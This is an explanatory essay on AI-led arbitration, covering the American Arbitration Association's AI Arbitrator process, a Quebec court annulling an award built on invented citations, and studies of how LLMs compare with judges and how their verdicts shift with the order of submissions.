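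The page lists the system's prizes but not how many cases it has handled. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a March article written with AI assistance, mentions a first official case, but this is weak evidence. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reported nearly the same figures from early testing three weeks before the launch. So the figures did not originally come from real customers' cases, and it is unclear how many such cases support them now.

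### From filing to award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the product page set out the process:

1. The claimant files online, names the sum in dispute, agrees to the rules and pays $2,500.
2. The respondent has 10 business days to agree to the process, and can add a brief reply or a counterclaim.
3. The claimant submits arguments and evidence, the respondent answers and the claimant replies. Each has 10 business days per turn.
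4. The AI summarises both sides' claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
5. The AI lists the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit. It then analyses them, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

Without extensions or a counterclaim, the deadlines add up to nine weeks, plus the time for the parties' comments. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, and the association replaces that person if a party objects, for example because of bias.

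Letting both sides correct the summaries is a good idea for any AI that rules on disputes. If the AI missed an email approving extra work, the builder can point that out before the mistake affects the result. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so if the AI understood the email but drew the wrong conclusion from it, only the human arbitrator can catch the error. After the award, the parties can ask for corrections to typing or arithmetic, but not to the decision.

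A lot therefore depends on the human arbitrator. The association insists that the AI doesn't decide cases, although under its own rules the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". Its launch rules had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and in 2026 it added "revising as needed". *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion article the association published in May, addresses the worry that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the drafts. It favors the view that they will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an experiment. That may be true of the first few dozen cases. The association could check whether arbitrators are vigilant by publishing how often they change the winner, and by slipping drafts with deliberate errors into their training.

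### Room for settlement

At any time before the award, the parties can agree to pause the case for up to 30 days, or longer if both want. The association encourages them to use the time to settle, with its own mediation service if they like. This steers them only very lightly, since nobody has to accept the invitation, the pause has an end date, and the parties still get their ruling if the talks fail. The arbitrator and the AI may consider only what the parties have put in their submissions, so an offer made during the pause doesn't automatically reach them.

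But the invitation is easy to overlook, and the AI doesn't suggest terms. Suppose a builder wants $40,000 and the client mainly wants the roof finished. The AI might well notice the possible trade while summarising their claims, but its task is to draft an award.

The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory. Both then get the same forecast, based on both sides' submissions, and neither can use it as evidence elsewhere. In the laboratory, a shared forecast like this seemed to keep some disputes from reaching a ruling.

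The association's Resolution Simulator is less promising as a way to help parties settle. According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the simulator gives a single party a simulated, non-binding decision to help that party plan and prepare for settlement talks. A careful user could also enter the other side's best arguments, but most people will probably describe their own case more fully, as they do with an ordinary chatbot.

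### What opting in shows

Both parties must choose the AI arbitrator. Mayer Brown quotes a speaker from the association as saying of the process that "no one can force you to do it." If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if a contract requires it.

This choice entitles the parties to a ruling. They have paid for a decision, prepared their submissions and accepted a timetable. An AI that began mediating without asking would be providing a different service, one that takes longer and requires them to reveal what they would accept. It would also be unfair to a party that had agreed to the process to get a quick answer.

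However, people may ask for a ruling only because they see no alternative. A builder whose client has stopped answering the phone may assume that talking is over, or a ruling may be the only option on the form. With the AI arbitrator, a contract may already require the parties to arbitrate, so they are choosing only between two kinds of ruling. Opting in then shows that they wanted a faster or cheaper decision, but not that they preferred a decision to a settlement. People can also benefit from mediation they didn't ask for, as the payment rates in Maine's small-claims courts suggest.

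But this only justifies telling people about the alternative, not choosing it for them. The judges in Maine had legal authority to send people to a mediator, whereas an AI has only the authority the parties gave it. The best time to ask the parties whether they want to try settlement talks is when they sign up, before they have spent weeks on submissions. The AI could ask each side privately and start talks only if both say yes, so that a party willing to settle doesn't look weak to one who isn't. If either says no, the AI should proceed with the ruling.

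### An award based on invented cases

In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan set aside an arbitrator's award because he concluded that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. It is the first publicly reported case of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

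A residential care provider in Montreal claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority for 23 months in which it was not paid. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the provider gave notice in August 2024. The arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late.

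To support that conclusion, the award cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four did not exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator's own reasoning cited no other authorities, and the award's remaining citations came from summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan had no expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI, but he found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

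The decision to dismiss the claim may still have been right. A Quebec court can't set aside an award just because the arbitrator misapplied the law, and Sheehan rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was against public policy. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. The court set the award aside because of how the arbitrator had reached it.

Sheehan gave several reasons why the chosen arbitrator must decide the case personally. Parties pick an arbitrator for that person's expertise and integrity. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential, so that the award reflects only their opinion. And writing out the reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. The last point is a problem for any system in which AI writes the reasons and a human reads them afterwards.

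He still allowed arbitrators to use AI research assistants and drafting tools, and an award with a few false references or only minor use of AI might be upheld. But Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if the citations were real. An arbitrator who copied the AI's reasoning and checked only the references would leave little evidence of having done so.

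Other courts may have to answer this question soon. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the Quebec provision closely resembles those in UNCITRAL's arbitration law and in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that a man who lost an arbitration against Valve made much the same argument in the United States, but the court dismissed his petition on jurisdictional grounds, so the argument remains untested there.

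The association's AI arbitrator is in a stronger position than the Quebec arbitrator, because both parties have agreed to let AI make a preliminary decision. But they haven't agreed to let a human sign that decision without reading it. By Sheehan's reasoning, an award signed that way would be open to challenge even if every citation were real.

Two flatmates who ask a chatbot to rule have chosen the AI itself, so nobody has delegated anything. But the same principle protects the procedure they chose. If they agreed to a ruling and the AI spends an hour mediating, it has departed from their agreement. Asking once whether they want to settle is too small a departure to matter, since Sheehan required a significant breach.

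### How GPT-4o compared with real judges

The Quebec case shows that AI can invent law. To test how well AI applies real law when someone supplies it, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students.

The case was an appeal by a military officer convicted of helping others commit war crimes. Two things varied. An earlier decision pointed either towards upholding the conviction or towards reversing it, and the defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal. The earlier decision was legally relevant, and the defendant's character was not supposed to be. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. These are the approximate shares that upheld the conviction:

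| | Precedent for upholding | Precedent for reversing | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4o and the students followed precedent and took little or no account of the defendant's character. The judges did nearly the opposite, but there were only 31 of them, so their odd response to precedent could be due to chance. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did. The judges had just an hour for the task.

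GPT-4o didn't always follow precedent either. It upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favored reversing them. The precedent wasn't binding, but Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards agreeing with the lower court. An AI with that bias would be a poor check on another neutral's ruling.

GPT-4o's response to instructions was also hard to predict. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, it still didn't, but it stopped responding to precedent.

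### Newer models were less uniform

Posner and Saran then tested six newer models, each at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. They also ran GPT-4o twice more. In 12 of these 14 runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1.

The newer models differed more over sympathy. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 at one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards him at one temperature, and sympathy had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro at either. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents, while several newer models could read everything. That explanation doesn't fit their set-up very well, because the details about the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the briefs,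 which GPT-4o received in full.

GPT-4.1 followed precedent at the higher temperature setting but tended to rule against it at the lower one. Parties never see this setting, and few would think to ask about it. A model can also be closer to the students than to the judges and still differ greatly from the students. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by almost 60.

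Posner and Saran doubt that following the rules more strictly makes an AI a better judge. Few people think law students judge better than experienced judges, and judges who bend a rule sometimes avoid a terrible result. This objection is weaker for arbitration, where the rules of law normally bind the arbitrator. Two companies arguing over an invoice probably want the contract applied, and so do most flatmates with a lease. Posner and Saran themselves can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results, which is close to the association's design.

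Still, their experiment involved one legal question with agreed facts. A construction dispute may depend on whether a wall was built properly, and the experiment did not test how well AI weighs photographs against an engineer's report.

The choice of model can matter even more than the temperature. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal and compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. The models were advising one party rather than ruling, and a model that advises a breach could still order full compensation for it. But parties who agree to an AI ruling should know which model will decide. The association's rules don't fix which version of the software decides a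 case, although they do fix which version of the rules governs it.

### Verdicts that change with the order

An AI's ruling should not depend on whose case it reads first. In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang audited AI models that judge which of two answers to a request is better (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). On a deliberately tricky set of 419 pairs, they swapped the order of the two answers and asked again. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, changed 32%.

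The figures come from text answers, not legal disputes, so they don't show how often an AI arbitrator would change its decision. In a dispute, the second submission replies to the first, and contracts and receipts are firmer evidence than the quality of two answers. But both parties are also trying to persuade the model. The buyer and seller personas showed that order can also matter when the two sides' interests conflict. The association's timetable also has a fixed order, in which the claimant speaks first and, unless there is a counterclaim, last.

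Asking the same model several times helps only a little. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five. The gain was small because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Reversing the order is more useful. If there is a right answer, a changed verdict shows that at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, although two matching verdicts can still both be wrong.

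### Settle, or ask a person?

Suppose an AI reverses the order of two flatmates' statements and its verdict on a $100 deposit changes. It could suggest that they settle, since its ruling would be little better than chance. Or it could pass the case to a person.

The answer depends on where the doubt comes from. If nobody photographed the room and the flatmates remember it differently, a person might be just as unsure, and settling is a reasonable way to share the risk. If the lease plainly answers the question but the AI is still unsure, the flatmate with the better case shouldn't lose out because of the AI's weakness.

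Suppose the AI wrongly rejects 15% of good claims and a person wrongly rejects 5%. A good $100 claim is then worth $85 on average if the AI decides it and $95 if the person does. If that flatmate settles for $85 because the AI is unreliable, they lose $10 that a better judge would have saved them. This resembles Fiss's complaint about people who settle because they can't afford a trial.

Sending every $100 case to a person would cost more than the $10 it saves. But if 15% of verdicts changed with the order and a human review cost $20, reviewing only those cases would add an average of $3 per dispute. For a $50,000 construction claim, the same improvement in accuracy is worth $5,000, so a human should review every claim of that size.

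With these checks, AI rulings are probably good enough to be the fallback in small disputes where the documents are clear and either party can ask for a person. There is less reason to trust them in large disputes or those that depend on whom to believe. Stronger models have replaced the ones in both studies and may well do better, but they still need testing on real disputes. The association could do this by comparing the AI's drafts with its arbitrators' old awards that it didn't use for training.

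Passing a case to a person also helps only if that person decides it on its merits. The judges in the war crimes experiment let sympathy sway them, and Sheehan found that the Quebec arbitrator let AI decide. A marketplace that promises human review should give the reviewer the original documents first, and the AI's verdict only after the reviewer has reached their own.
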